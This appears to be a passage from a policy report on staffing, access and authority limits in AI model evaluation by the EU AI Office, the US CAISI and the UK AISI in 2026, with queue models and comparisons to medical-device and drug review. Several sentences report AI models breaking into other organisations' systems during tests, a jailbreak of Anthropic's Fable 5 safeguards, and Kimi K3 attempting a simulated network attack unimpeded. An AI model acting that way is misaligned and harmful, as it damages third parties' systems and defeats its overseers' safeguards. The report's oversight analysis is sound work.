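| Release goes ahead, tests whenever the team is free | 44% without a full test | 44% without a full test |
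| Release goes ahead, large developers interrupt small ones | 38% without a full test | 65% without a full test |

Regulators test small developers' models last in both the second and fourth rows. In the second row, small developers can't sell their models for most of a year, while in the fourth they sell on schedule and mostly avoid examination, and any harm falls on other people. The same decision about whom to test first can therefore lead to complaints that regulators favour big companies and to complaints that they overlook small ones.

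The choice is less stark in practice, because agencies can start late, test an earlier version of the model, or keep testing after its release. Testing after release still helps with closed models, because the developer can strengthen the safeguards or withdraw access.

### The AI Office's first requests

The EU AI Office, which has a small enforcement staff, made its first formal requests for information in August 2026. It demanded documents and explanations, which take much less staff time to obtain than test results.

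The requests almost certainly went out on 24 August, the date given in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the Commission had already sent requests to more than 30 companies. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) places on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

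Reports also differ on how many companies received questions. Mondaq reports that the copyright questions alone went to more than 30 companies. But in October Virkkunen said that the safety questions had gone to about ten companies and the copyright questions to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Those two figures add up to roughly the total that Borak reported, so "more than 30" is more likely to be the combined total.

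The two groups received quite different questions. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) lists the subjects for the most advanced developers:

- protection of the model and its physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by other AI systems
- the access that outside evaluators receive, and what the developer does with their safety recommendations
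- monitoring of how people use the model after release.

The second group had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules and provide summaries of their training data. None had published such a summary yet.

This is a sensible way to divide scarce staff time. Missing summaries are easy to identify, and a company can supply one without having its model tested, while answers about safety have to be read by experts. But a small developer could then satisfy the AI Office's copyright questions without anyone asking whether its model could help somebody make a weapon.

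The AI Office also used the requests to pass some of the testing to the companies. Virkkunen said the Commission had sent guidelines on how outside evaluations should work because evaluating advanced models takes great expertise and enough time. The Commission was also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German news site Heise. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, a post that was still vacant in autumn 2025.

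The replies created a second round of work. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the AI Office was still analysing the answers in early November, about eleven weeks after the first requests. That period includes the time the companies took to reply, so it doesn't show how quickly the staff read the answers. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents their models had caused, which models had caused them and which incidents had happened in Europe. Both companies had reported incidents, but Virkkunen said that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

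An examination of this kind passes through several queues. Staff read the first replies, send more questions, may hold a structured dialogue with the provider, arrange access and only then test the model. Faster reading would shorten the whole process only if evaluators were free to start testing sooner; otherwise, the delay would move to the testing stage.

Enforcement of the Digital Services Act gives some idea of how quickly AI cases are likely to move. Christoph notes that the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months after the law's duties took effect, but none of its early cases produced a fine in the first year. If AI cases moved at a similar pace, several newer models would overtake the one under investigation before the case ended. The outcome could still matter if it changed how the company tests its later models.

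### What signing the Code changes

The AI Office also varies its scrutiny according to whether a provider has signed the Code of Practice. It checks signatories mainly against the Code, while companies that haven't signed must show by other means that they comply with the Act, for instance with a gap analysis that compares their measures with those in the Code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies that haven't signed may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they are doing.

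Signatories' documents follow one pattern, so staff can read them faster. Suppose a signatory's documents take one staff-week and a non-signatory's take three. Twenty signatories and ten non-signatories would need 50 staff-weeks. If five of the ten signed, the total would fall by a fifth, to 40. For a busy team, that could shorten the wait by much more than a fifth.

The split between signatories and non-signatories doesn't follow company size. The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* includes OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but also little-known firms such as Dweve and Open Hippo. Meta, one of the world's largest technology companies, hasn't signed, according to Christoph, so it should in principle face closer scrutiny than some very small firms that have. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and has to show that it complies on transparency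 and copyright in another way.

But not signing is probably harder for a small firm. Meta can pay lawyers to write a gap analysis, while a firm of 15 people may have to take an engineer off other work. This gives the small firm a good reason to sign even if it would prefer different safety measures.

Signing is also a promise about conduct, not evidence that a model is safe. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed, yet models from both companies broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The AI Office was right to put the November questions to them despite their signatures. If staff relied more on signatures to save time, they would give the least attention to a group that includes most of the leading developers.

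### Medical devices show what compulsory approval can do

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) provides evidence on the first arrangement, in which products wait. Apart from transitional exemptions, manufacturers generally need a certificate before they can sell any but the lowest-risk devices. Notified bodies, which are organisations that national governments designate to assess devices, issue the certificates. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies with about 79 percent of the market, gives running totals for its members in its *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026).

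| End of year | Applications so far | Certificates so far | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,661 | 180 | 1,481 |
| 2021 | 4,666 | 892 | 3,774 |
| 2022 | 9,615 | 2,439 | 7,176 |
| 2023 | 14,539 | 4,873 | 9,666 |
| 2024 | 20,935 | 9,683 | 11,252 |
| 2025 | 25,978 | 13,953 | 12,025 |

The difference grew every year, though more slowly after 2022. In 2022, notified bodies received about three applications for every certificate they issued. In 2025, they received 5,043 applications and issued 4,270 certificates, so they were close to keeping up. At the 2025 rate, they would need almost three years to issue another 12,025 certificates, even if nobody else applied.

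Some of those 12,025 applications have been refused and manufacturers may have withdrawn others, so not all of them are in a queue. Figures for all notified bodies in February 2025 allow a correction for refusals. GMP Compliance's *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices* reports 28,489 applications, 12,177 certificates and 650 refusals, which leaves 15,662 applications, or 55 percent, with neither a certificate nor a refusal.

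Long waits also come partly from the time manufacturers spend with the file, not only from a shortage of assessors. In a Commission survey published in August 2025, 60 percent of notified bodies took 13 to 18 months to assess both a product and its maker's quality management, and another 29 percent took 19 to 24 months. On average, the manufacturer had the file for 58 percent of the time, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*. In a typical 15-month case, that would be nearly nine months, so faster assessment could shorten only the other six months or so.

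Incomplete applications accounted for 39 percent of refusals, and applications outside what the notified body was allowed to certify accounted for another 26 percent. Manufacturers with experienced regulatory staff can avoid both mistakes more easily. The mistakes probably hurt small manufacturers more, though these figures don't separate firms by size.

Some companies respond to slow approval by offering fewer products. A study by the consultancy EY for the Commission found that more than half of the EU's device companies had reduced their product ranges to cope with the rules, according to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates issued*. Falling demand can then shorten a queue even if approval is no faster. The AI Office's waiting times would also fall if AI developers stopped offering models in Europe because testing took too long.

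The device figures can't predict how long AI tests would take. Notified bodies handle thousands of applications a year, while frontier developers release perhaps a few dozen models. A device may stay on sale for many years, so its manufacturer can recover the cost of a 15-month wait, but a frontier model would be long out of date after a wait of that length. Developers would therefore have strong reasons to avoid compulsory testing unless the waits were much shorter than those for device certification.

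### Who gets through drug review faster

Mary Olson's *Firm Characteristics and the Speed of FDA Approval* (1997) found that drug review times at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) varied with the characteristics of the company applying. One possible explanation is that some companies have captured the regulator, meaning that it serves their interests instead of the public's. Daniel Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) offers another. In his formal model, a regulator that learns about products and responds to political pressure can end up protecting some producers even though the industry doesn't control it.

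Familiarity could have a similar effect in AI testing. An agency that has tested five of a company's models already has a secure connection, knows whom to call and has some idea how far to trust the company's own results. The sixth test will probably take less time than a new company's first, even if the staff treat both companies fairly.

But the drug studies are little help in estimating how large the effect would be for AI. A company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so a faster review is worth a lot of money. A developer that can release its model without waiting for the test gains much less from a faster one. FDA reviewers also work mainly from trials that the company has already run, whereas AI evaluators carry out many of the tests themselves.

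### Whether small developers gain or lose

At present, small developers seem more likely to escape deep examination than to suffer from waiting for it. The AI Office sent its safety questions to about ten companies, the US testing agreements are with large ones, and no oversight body can delay a small firm's release just by being slow. The hypothetical biology model that none of the automatic selection rules caught would never enter a testing queue.

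Paperwork can still burden small firms more. A request that takes eight staff-weeks to answer would use 9 percent of annual staff time at a firm with two compliance staff, each working 44 weeks, but only 0.2 percent at a company with 100. The maximum fine is also larger relative to a small firm's turnover. It is 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with €20 million in turnover could be fined up to €15 million, even though 3 percent of its turnover is only €600,000. The Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so it is unlikely to impose anything close to the maximum for a late reply.

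Contacts with the Commission also seem to matter. Virkkunen said that the August requests didn't go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. The AI Office prefers to check compliance through these dialogues, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. A firm without a Brussels office may not know how to start a dialogue, and may first hear from the AI Office through a formal request.

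Large companies don't always use their advantage, though. An AI Office official said in March 2026 that some smaller providers had been forthcoming, while larger ones hesitated to share information, including the compulsory summary of training data (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). A small firm may have fewer secrets to protect and more to gain from a regulator's advice. This is one official's impression from before enforcement began, but it is a good reason not to judge a company's cooperation by its size.

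If testing before release became compulsory, the order of the queue would matter much more. Many small firms' models might need shorter tests because they have fewer capabilities to examine. Suppose these shorter tests took two weeks on average, the large developers' tests took four, and models arrived as often as before.

| Order of testing | Wait for large developers | Wait for small developers | Average over all models |
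|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers first | 6.5 weeks | 21.7 weeks | 10.3 weeks |
| Order of arrival | 8.7 weeks | 8.7 weeks | 8.7 weeks |
| Small developers first | 9.6 weeks | 2.9 weeks | 7.9 weeks |

If small developers were tested first, instead of everyone being tested in order of arrival, each large developer would wait about one week longer and each small one almost six weeks less. The average wait would also fall, because short tests delay the rest of the queue less than long ones do.

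An agency might still have good reason to test a large developer's model first, for example if millions of people were waiting to use it. With these test lengths, that order is better only if a week's delay to a large developer's model matters more than twice as much as a week's delay to a small developer's. The advantage of testing small firms first would also shrink if their tests took longer than expected. This could easily happen when an agency has never worked with a firm and has to arrange secure access from scratch.

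## How political decisions redirect staff and access

Politicians and senior officials can change what evaluators do without adding or removing posts. They set an agency's mission, choose its leaders and decide what it may publish. When a model's developer is based in their country, they can also influence which foreign agencies get to test it. The Trump administration did all of this in 2026, and some of its decisions affected evaluators in London and Brussels.

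### What the American centre is for

When the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, it criticised "censorship and regulations" used in the name of national security. It said the new centre would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation, according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre: spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries. Of these, only secure deployment clearly calls for testing American models for danger.

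The centre's published work in July fits these priorities. It released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, according to NIST (2026). Six days later, it and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released only a week earlier.

Work chosen for competitive reasons can still produce evidence about safety. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The evaluators concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone told it to and gave it access to the network. This finding is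 useful because anyone would soon be able to download the model. But the assessment left the same cyber specialists less time that week for American models, which scored higher.

### Who runs it

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, led CAISI for four days in April 2026. The Commerce Department says it chose someone else while Burns was still completing his entry formalities (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that White House officials removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Transformer also reports that the White House stepped in. The department's account is compatible with these reports if it was carrying out a White House decision.

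His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, and the administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Arvind Raman then took over as acting head while remaining director of NIST. In November the centre still had no permanent leader, the Associated Press reported.

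It is unclear how much Burns's removal reduced testing. According to Transformer, the centre's evaluators carried on with testing and research. But most people who know how to evaluate frontier models have worked for one of a few developers, so the removal may discourage some of them from applying. Past employment at a developer doesn't always disqualify someone, since Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, is the centre's head of AI safety.

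The centre also lost influence to other parts of government. A national security memo from early June named security officials but not CAISI in its section on AI threats. Some officials complained that Executive Order 14409, signed the same week, gave a new group work that the centre was already doing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. If both groups build and run cyber tests, they will need more of the same scarce specialists. In July, the White House started Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, and NDTV notes that CAISI wasn't among the participants.

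### What it may publish

In May 2026, White House officials told CAISI to take down its announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI while they finished the executive order. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. Hindustan Times attributes both instructions to people familiar with the matter.

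Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected on 30 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Budd's office, reproduces the letter. Budd accepted that the NSA should do classified cyber work, but argued that CAISI should work alongside it and publish "to the extent possible", because open findings help outside researchers and companies do their own testing.

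Reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research are too broad. Its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out after Budd's letter, and it helped publish the incident guidance in October. Both July assessments were of Chinese models, so the restriction may have applied mainly to American ones, but nobody in the administration has confirmed this.

Agencies also get less from scarce staff time when test results go unpublished. If three agencies each spend 40 staff-weeks on the same standard test because they can't see one another's results, they use 120 staff-weeks where 40 might have been enough. CAISI and AISI have an agreement to share research and testing, so the loss falls mainly on the EU AI Office, national authorities and companies that want to know whether a model is safe to install.

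### The decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

Mythos 5 is an Anthropic model with strong cyber capabilities, and Fable 5 is its public version, with more safeguards. In June 2026, Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, warned the administration about a jailbreak, a way around these safeguards. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive that export controls were coming. Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models* reports that the export control order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and that Anthropic shut both down for everyone because it couldn't sort its users by nationality.

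CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before the shutdown, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence. It attributes the decision to a contest among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and David Sacks, the former AI adviser.

CAISI had more say over the models' return. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had fixed the problem, but CAISI and the NSA found the changes inadequate and Anthropic had to make more. The models came back on 1 July. This account, from Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), relies on a single US official, who had an interest in presenting the process as technical, but it is the best evidence that CAISI's findings affected a major decision.

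Cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness. CAISI could have tested this claim by trying the jailbreak on models from Anthropic's rivals. If the experts were right, the reason for shutting down only Anthropic's models would have been much weaker. Whether CAISI ran this test isn't public.

The dispute also used up staff time that managers couldn't have planned for. If ten evaluators worked on nothing else for the three weeks, that would be 30 staff-weeks, enough to screen three models at the rate assumed earlier.

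Improvised decisions in the same period also affected OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Its release was on hold in early July while OpenAI held daily technical talks with the government, without knowing what officials had agreed with Anthropic. Transformer describes CAISI as peripheral to both the delay and the later approval. The people Axios spoke to wanted a process with clear standards and timelines. With such a process, evaluators would also know in advance which results would lead to a delay.

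### Moving officials towards the White House

The White House has been involved in running the centre since about April 2026, when Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage it with him. The three senior officials the administration planned to move in October would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA. By 8 November, the White House had asked officials at the centre to report informally to one of its offices, two former government officials told the Associated Press.

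Critics fear that the centre will lose its independence. They think the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry, or let politics decide questions about cybersecurity and biological weapons. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, adds that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

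Others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. He also said he wanted experts to join the government for tours of duty. An official who takes part in White House meetings would also be more likely to be heard than Fall was in June.

Both readings may be right, because an agency can gain influence and lose independence at the same time. The centre already had limited independence, since it belongs to a department whose secretary acted on Trump's direction in June. It would lose some distance from the people who decide on releases, which matters most when a test result is inconvenient. One sign of independence would be if it resumed publishing results on American models, including bad ones. More money would be easier to see in the budget, but nobody had announced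 any by November.

### British access

Until September 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's models before release. That month, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, who leads Parliament's committee on business and trade, that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes the letter.

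Later that month, Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The stated purpose was to ensure American systems were secure before foreign partners received the models. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior US official as saying this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". AISI's early work on GPT-6 Astra is consistent with that claim if US agencies had tested the model first, but neither government has said whether they had.

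A request to wait is milder than a ban, but it can have a similar effect when the release date is fixed. Suppose a developer has a finished model four weeks before release. The British agency from the earlier example has 40 evaluators, equivalent to 24 people testing full time, so it could provide 96 staff-weeks before release, more than the 40 a standard test requires. If American evaluators had the model to themselves for the first three weeks, the British agency could provide only 24 staff-weeks and would need about 67 evaluators to finish the test in time.

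On 12 October, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so testing a Google model doesn't show that AISI had regained the access it lost. AISI also ran its Zero Energy test on GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model it tested in the summer, which is better evidence that it had regained access to OpenAI's models. Narayan said he was confident about future access but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

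### European access

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI tested it and published the results, but EU agencies had much less access. Politico contacted officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's said that it had opened talks with Anthropic. The German agency hadn't been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

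The US government, as well as Anthropic, limited access to Mythos. TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model* reports that in spring White House officials rejected Anthropic's plan to give the model to several dozen more organisations. In late May, Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the US order of 12 June interrupted their talks on the scope of that access. Some early testers, including the companies Cisco and Dragos, kept their access to the preview version while ENISA was cut off, according to Constantin (2026), *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

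ENISA had received Mythos 5 by 10 September, more than three months after the offer and five months after the preview. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA didn't get. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, credited "constructive engagement" with the company (Business Standard, *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release*, 2026).

The prospect of EU legal demands may have made Anthropic more willing to negotiate. In May, the Commission had signalled that from August it would be able to demand access to such models, according to Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026). But an EU demand can't exempt an American company from US export controls, and an EU official admitted to AFP that the problem could happen again.

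Washington also puts pressure on European regulators. In January, Kratsios told a House hearing that the administration was defending American companies from "stifling" foreign regulation, as Lima-Strong reports in *Transcript* (2026). EU investigations under other laws had already led to fines worth billions of dollars and angered Washington. The EU official told AFP that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology. This is one anonymous official's view, and no AI Act case is known to have stopped for this reason. If officials did hold back, evaluators could finish their work on time and no action would follow.

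Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act for the European Parliament, thinks the AI Office has far too few staff for the risks. Responding to doubts about the Act, Regnier said its rules are "fully fit for purpose" and have already forced providers to hand over information, though he gave no details. This doesn't address Benifei's concern about staffing, because even a well-written law needs people to apply it. Benifei also asked for political backing and operational independence, according to The New Indian Express.

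### How pressure reorders a queue

Drug regulation offers more decisions in which to look for outside pressure. In *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), Carpenter compared how long the FDA took to review different drugs, controlling for many clinical factors. Reviews were faster when the richest organisation representing patients with the disease had more money, and when the disease received more media coverage. The number of patient groups also mattered, though the relationship wasn't linear.

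Review times didn't respond to changes in the party or ideology of presidents, congressional majorities or oversight committees. Carpenter concluded that political influence worked mainly through signals from patient groups and the media about which diseases people cared about. So pressure can move some products forward even when no politician orders it. Other explanations are still possible, because diseases with rich patient groups and a lot of coverage may differ from others in ways that his clinical controls missed.

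If the number of reviewers stays the same, speeding up the review of a favoured drug is likely to delay others, just as small developers waited longer in the queueing example because large developers had priority. Something similar may have happened in June, when a warning from one large company led several agencies to work together for three weeks on two models. But unlike in the FDA case, White House officials intervened directly, and the pressure was first to shut the models down and then to bring them back.

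Deadlines also put pressure on agencies. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012) that FDA decisions piled up just before the agency's review deadlines. Carpenter explained in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) that investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to weigh in as a deadline approaches, and that the agency fears their criticism more than any financial penalty. The 30-day limit on US access to covered frontier models could similarly mean that most findings reach officials in the last few days. Carpenter proposed that Congress pay for more FDA staff, so he treated outside pressure and the shortage of reviewers as connected problems.

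### Whether authority and access run out before staff do

Transformer argues that even a budget as large as AISI's might not give the American centre the authority it needs, because nobody has to act on the centre's findings. This is a serious alternative to the view that a shortage of staff is the bottleneck. If it is right, governments that hire more evaluators will get more reports that change nothing. The disputes of 2026 allow a rough test of the two explanations.

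| Case | What held evaluators back | Would more evaluators have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI and the shutdown of Mythos and Fable | Senior officials could decide without its findings | Probably not |
| AISI and Mythos 5.1 | Only US organisations had access | No |
| ENISA and Mythos 5 | Negotiations and US export controls | No |
| CAISI and AISI on Kimi K3 | The way the model was hosted limited the choice of tests | Probably not |
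| The AI Office and the first safety replies | Reading and follow-up questions, plus the companies' own delays | Possibly |

Most of these cases suggest that authority and access limit testing more than staffing does, but they are a biased sample. Journalists report when a government blocks a model, whereas hardly anyone outside an agency notices when a tired team cuts a biology test from four weeks to one. The cases also involve the most famous models, for which officials care most about access. Many smaller models go untested because nobody has time to test them, not because of a political dispute.

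AISI's record is the best evidence on the other side. AISI has no more legal power than CAISI, but according to Transformer, the developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. AISI's larger staff and budget probably explain part of the difference. Its standing in government may also help, since its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. CAISI may also have found vulnerabilities that the companies didn't publish.

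A simple formula shows when each explanation holds. Let A be the number of models an agency can get access to in a year, K the number its staff could test, and D the share of tests that change somebody's decision. The number of decisions it influences is

min(A, K) × D,

where min(A, K) is the smaller of the two numbers. Suppose staff could test 12 models, developers provide nine, and D is 0.2. The agency then influences 1.8 decisions a year. Doubling the staff changes nothing, full access raises the figure to 2.4, and doubling D raises it to 3.6. If staff could test only six models, however, the agency would influence 1.2 decisions, and doubling the staff would raise this to 1.8.

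The three quantities affect one another, although the formula treats them as separate. Hiring can raise D because a larger staff can test in more depth, and officials find it harder to dismiss a well-supported result. Good evaluators also give developers a reason to offer access, because they find flaws that the company missed. Late access can make an otherwise sufficient staff too small, as in the example of the three-week American review.

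An agency could tell from its own records whether it lacks access, staff or authority. If evaluators sit idle while lawyers negotiate, it probably lacks access. If models are available but nobody tests them, it probably lacks staff. If officials receive serious findings and never respond, it lacks authority. AISI, CAISI and the AI Office don't publish such records, so outsiders have to judge mostly from disputes reported in the press.

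## Adding capacity from outside the agency

An agency that has access to models but too few evaluators can give some of the work to private firms, auditors, research centres, foreign institutes or software. But the agency has to check what they produce, which also takes staff time.

Suppose an outside firm runs a standard test that would have taken the agency 40 staff-weeks. The agency spends r staff-weeks reading the firm's report and repeats the whole test in a share f of cases, so it spends an average of r + 40 × f staff-weeks per test. If r is 4 and the agency repeats one test in ten, the average is 8 staff-weeks, and ten tests take 80 staff-weeks instead of 400. If it repeats half of them, ten tests take 240. If it repeats none, ten tests take only 40, but its evaluators slowly lose the practice they need to recognise a bad report.

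| Source of help | Work that leaves the agency | Supervision that remains | Who pays | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators | Testing models | Reading reports, repeating some tests | Donors, developers or governments | The developer restricts access |
| Auditors | Checking that developers follow safety rules | Vetting auditors, reading audits | Developers | The auditor goes easy on a client |
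| EU scientific panel | Spotting risks and giving advice | The AI Office decides what to do | Mainly the EU | Experts have too little time or information |
| Federally funded research centres | Technical assessment | Agencies take the final decision | The US government | They compete for the same specialists |
| Foreign institutes | A share of the tests | Comparing and spot-checking results | Each government | A government cuts off access |
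| Automated tools | Running and grading tests | People check samples | The agency | One error affects every test |

### Independent evaluators

If METR's 30 staff divided their time like the hypothetical agency's evaluators, they would supply 30 × 44 × 0.6 = 792 staff-weeks of testing a year, three-quarters of the agency's own supply. But METR specialises in AI agents, so it couldn't take over an agency's biology tests. And an evaluator who leaves AISI for METR's higher pay doesn't increase the total supply of testing.

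METR relies mainly on donations and doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations. This protects its judgement, but it still depends on those companies for access. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* points out that AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see or do without their evaluations altogether. A developer can also weaken a test, for example by providing the model only a few days before release or by withholding the version without safeguards.

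Embedded evaluators work inside the company and could see much more. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to such an arrangement in September 2026 and that OpenAI promised to match it. An evaluator present during training could notice risks months before the finished model reaches AISI. But the company controls the evaluator's computer and building access, and someone who works beside its engineers every day may come to see problems as they do. An agency gains capacity only if the evaluators are allowed to report to it without asking the company first.

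Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants compulsory government reviews, argues that outside organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He is promoting his own bill, but he is probably right that weapons tests require clearances. Many tests of how an agent behaves on ordinary software tasks, however, don't require clearances.

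### Auditors under state law

Under the new American laws, an auditor mainly checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework and the law, rather than evaluating what its model can do. A developer with a lax framework could therefore pass its audit with a dangerous model, so audits replace much less of an agency's testing than one might expect from the name.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Must developers hire an auditor? | Who vets the auditor? | Main date |
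|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Yes, large ones | The developer, under standards in the law | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026 | No | A state agency, if the auditor applies | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026 | No | Auditors register with the state | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
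| Great American AI Act | Draft, not law | Yes, large ones | CAISI would license auditors | None yet |

Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires an audit. The requirement applies to developers above the same compute and revenue thresholds as in California. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the auditor must understand frontier model safety and assesses the developer's compliance and internal controls each year. A developer that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation. A $1 million penalty would be 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

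These auditors receive little supervision. The developer chooses its own auditor and, within 30 days of receiving the report, sends a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials who see only the redacted copy will find it hard to judge the auditor's work. A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before final passage also lets developers restrict auditors' notes and require them to read documents on company premises. Such rules protect trade secrets and model security, but they also make the auditor's work harder to check later.

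In its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), the technology industry group NetChoice called the audit duty impossible to meet, arguing that frontier safety audits have no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods. NetChoice represents companies that would rather not face such rules, but California's timetable partly supports its objection. California has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for expert auditors, the day Illinois' audits begin. The first Illinois auditors will probably have to work out their methods as they go.

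California's SB 813 creates a status called "independent verification organisation" for auditors with proven expertise. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) instructs the state's Government Operations Agency to write the criteria and procedures for designating them. These organisations may charge market rates to the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Nobody has to hire one before developing or releasing a model, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary.

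Legislators rewrote SB 813 several times, so summaries of it can mislead. GovBuddy's summary still describes a new state commission with the power to charge fees. The signed text has neither, so the Government Operations Agency gets the work without a fee to pay for it. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) also show how the incentive to use an auditor shrank. At first, courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care. That would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, and also to look for a lenient certifier. The final law treats an audit only as relevant evidence.

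AB 1405 covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), forbids anyone from selling or conducting such an audit without registering, starting in 2029. Auditors have to describe their methods and any certifications, but the law doesn't require officials to test their competence before registering them. The audit report goes to the company that paid for it, and there is no general duty to send it to the state.

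The law has some useful protections. Auditors can't review their own work, and a firm can't assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the client for the matter under audit. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from joining a client for a year after an audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job with the client only during the audit, so an auditor hoping for a better-paid job there can apply the week after signing the report.

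Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she expects California's laws to be a first step towards more required audits. She also said audits work best when there is a defined standard. California's laws may help build a supply of auditors, but for now they don't create much demand for audits.

### The federal drafts

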